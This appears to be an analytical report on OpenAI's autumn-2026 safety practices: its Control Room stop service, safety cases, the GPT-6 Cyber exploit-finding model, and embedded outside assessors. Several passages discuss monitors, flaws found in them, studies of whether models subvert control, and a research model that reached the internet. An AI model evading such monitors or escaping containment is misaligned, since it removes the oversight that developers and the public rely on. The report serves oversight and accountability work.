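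By November OpenAI had built part of this into its research systems. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central service that tracks research jobs and can stop them. Each job must have an identifier, and the software running the model checks it with the service every time the job needs output. If the job has lost its authorisation or the service has failed, the model produces nothing. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) reports that OpenAI requires an approved safety case for every research job in which a model acts as an agent.

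Control Room stops output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. In the September incident, most of the known delay came before that decision, in the 15 minutes before the alert and the three minutes before a person looked at it. A monitoring model can now order a stop itself, which removes the wait for a human but not the time needed to notice a problem.

On 18 November OpenAI explained how its protections change as a model passes the safety reviews between research, internal use and release. During research, OpenAI relies mostly on isolation and monitoring because it cannot yet trust the model's alignment. Once employees start using a model, it may have access to the wider internet, Slack messages and the company's code, so alignment and controls on the surrounding system matter more.

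These practices overlap with the Preparedness Framework but differ from it in several ways.

| | Preparedness Framework, version 2 | Practices described in autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What calls for a review | A model that could plausibly reach a High or Critical threshold | A move to the next stage, or an agentic research job |
| Main documents | Capabilities Report and Safeguards Report | Safety case |
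| What OpenAI judges | Whether safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk of severe harm | Whether the combined protections suit the model's capabilities and access |
| Review | The Safety Advisory Group (SAG) recommends, leadership decides, and a board committee oversees | The SAG may review decisions, and the board committee may oversee them |
| Status | Published framework | Published posts, with a framework to codify the safety-case practices still in progress |

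The safety cases and stage reviews were therefore used alongside the framework. In May, OpenAI (2026) said that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to severe risks, and it announced a revision in August.

The new practices are stronger in that they apply to internal use and training even before a model reaches a threshold, but they are weaker as promises because OpenAI can change a practice described only in a post more easily than a rule in its framework. Skipping a safety case also probably would not breach SB 53, which binds a developer to its published framework. The company's other public statements may still have legal weight, since California's lawsuit against OpenAI does not rest on SB 53.

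### GPT-6 Cyber

On 5 November OpenAI released a second model with a Critical rating, GPT-6 Cyber, which it built to find and exploit security flaws. CNA reports that the model went to a small group of vetted customers in Daybreak Red, OpenAI's access tier for authorised work such as testing a client's defences by attacking them. OpenAI planned to offer it to every approved Daybreak Red customer within weeks. OpenAI had rated the previous version, GPT-5.6 Cyber, as High.

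OpenAI said its researchers had used GPT-6 Cyber to find 81 previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser, all of which its maker, Mozilla, rated high severity. The model also helped develop working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system. Of those flaws, 588 were previously unknown. OpenAI had reported 304 critical Linux findings to the maintainers, with proposed patches.

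These numbers are strong evidence of skill against hardened, widely used software. They don't show that the model meets the whole Critical definition, which requires it to work without human guidance. CNA describes researchers using the model but not how much they directed it.

CNA's summary of the launch covers what the model found, its rating and who may use it. It includes no safeguard test results, so it does not show whether OpenAI kept its promise in the framework to publish information on safeguards with a major deployment at this level. OpenAI could also argue that a release to a few customers is not a major deployment.

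GPT-6 Cyber exists to do work that OpenAI's public models refuse, so refusals offer less protection. Safety depends more on how carefully OpenAI vets customers, how quickly it notices a stolen account and how well it protects the weights. Outsiders need evidence about those measures to judge whether limited access is enough.

### Why outside testers wanted to work inside the companies

In September, Anthropic promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, with "employee-like access". Until then, outside testers had usually received a nearly finished model shortly before release.

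Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development. The tests also reveal little about a company's own controls, such as whether its monitors cover every place where a model runs. In its *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo proposed that outsiders test specific safety claims made by the developer. It warned that these evaluations might achieve little if their findings had little influence on decisions.

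OpenAI had already tried a small version of this. From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood Research, another safety non-profit, each sent one researcher to examine OpenAI's monitoring. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the two groups found several vulnerabilities, and that OpenAI said it had patched those affecting its production safeguards. The groups had not verified the fixes. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary in October. OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and the groups could not independently disclose what it had removed.

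### Four assessments at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names four assessors, including Goodfire, which studies models' internal workings, and Transluce, a non-profit that evaluates how models behave.

| Assessor | Subject | Time and access |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether training encourages models to subvert control, whether tests bring this out, whether it has happened in internal use, and whether monitors could detect the reasoning behind it | Six people for four months, with agreed models, training data and monitoring systems |
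| Goodfire | Models' internal workings during training, to find and correct unwanted behaviour | "Deep access" to internal models and systems |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including failures its own tests may have missed | Saved versions of the model, training and test records, and monitoring records from that run |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests after the main training | Six weeks from early December, with a handful of models and their raw reasoning |

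METR can set its own priorities within the selected run. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that this assessment was narrower than the broad survey of misalignment METR had proposed in October. A second METR assessment, of OpenAI's monitors, still depended on agreement about its scope.

Goodfire's position is different because its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, although it will also publish findings. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that this looked much like contract work. He also cited a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down.

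### What the assessors may publish

Apollo will write two reports. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. It can publish what it learns in conversation with an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, though it may say that OpenAI declined to confirm a point. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to explain its conditions and limits an essential part of the agreement. METR and Redwood had less freedom in the summer.

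Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out similar redaction terms and a further limit. Transluce will work with at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it cannot publish results about such models. This limit is serious because OpenAI's recent trouble came largely from models it had not released, including one of those in the Hugging Face attack and the research model that reached the internet in September.

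The complete Transluce report will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce raises any disagreement first with its contact at OpenAI, then with executives and the committee, and can approach the committee directly if that fails. This process lets assessors bypass the managers whose work they examine, but it provides no appeal outside OpenAI.

Transluce accepts no payment for the pilot. OpenAI pays for computing power and supplies devices and workspace. It must approve the people Transluce sends and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. OpenAI's protocols for embedded assessments also include conflict disclosures and cool-off periods. AI companies worry that assessors might take trade secrets to rivals, according to The Straits Times.

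None of the four had an early deadline. Transluce's six weeks end in mid-January 2027 at the earliest, and Apollo's pilot will last four months.

### Assessing models or assessing compliance

The four assessors have agreed to study models, training, tests and monitors. Mowshowitz objects that none of them will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, which he regards as an embedded evaluator's main job.

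He is right about the stated scopes, although some of the work comes close. Apollo's finding on whether monitors can detect subversion could support or undermine a safety case. Transluce will read safety case documents, and a second assessment planned for early 2027 would cover how test results inform releases. But nobody has been assigned to decide whether OpenAI should have halted development of GPT-6 Astra, or whether the SAG reviewed a model when the framework required it. An assessor could find that a safeguard works badly without being asked whether OpenAI broke a promise by relying on it.

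In its November investigation of Anthropic, METR measured the rate of progress on which the company's AI research threshold depends, showing that outsiders can contribute such evidence without a formal compliance role. Anthropic did not count the investigation towards its promise of embedded evaluators. *OpenAI vendos gjashtë vlerësues të Apollo Research brenda kompanisë*, an Albanian article from 24 Ore, reports, citing TechCrunch, that OpenAI appeared to be the first of the two companies to act on a promise of this kind.

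### How far the access falls short

Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, as saying that the assessors' access was very narrow and that only two of them seemed free to talk to employees. None of the assessors could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved approaches Apollo, Apollo must tell OpenAI before they have a substantive conversation, which would discourage anyone who wanted to report a problem quietly.

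OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time. It said assessors can ask to speak to other employees and request official statements about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, said the access covered the tools and models most important for assessing key safety claims.

Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed saw the announcement as a retreat from Altman's pledge. The three, who had worked closely with METR on its Hugging Face report, argued that the new terms would make it easy for OpenAI to hide things. One of them, Mikita Balesni, recalled outside auditors negotiating for small improvements in access, despite Altman's public commitment. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI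 has the final say over much of what the assessors can investigate. The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI.

The main criticism doesn't depend on the dismissed researchers or Mother Jones, who have their own disputes with OpenAI. Transluce itself says that its access is not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI presented the programme as support for its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement it signed in September. The programme may well meet the accord's requirement for independent assessments of safety controls, but it does not yet satisfy Altman's pledge.

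Outside testers still have much better access than before. Apollo had three days to examine GPT-6 Astra. It will now have four months, and can study earlier versions of models during training. A problem found at that stage can still lead OpenAI to change how it trains or uses a model, if its managers act on the finding.

### A proposal for shared thresholds

By 1 December OpenAI was proposing thresholds that all leading developers would share. People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* reports that Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wanted companies to show that they had sufficient safeguards before passing each level. At the first level, developers would mainly have to show that they could still monitor their models.

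The proposal keeps the if-then structure of the existing frameworks but measures capability more generally. OpenAI suggested using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, together with other tests. Perplexity could reveal a general advance before anyone knows what new harm it makes possible. But InfoCom reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, admitted that perplexity values are hard to compare between companies and do not reflect gains from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI calculated its published values with internal code, so outsiders cannot verify them. OpenAI also left open who would enforce the limits.
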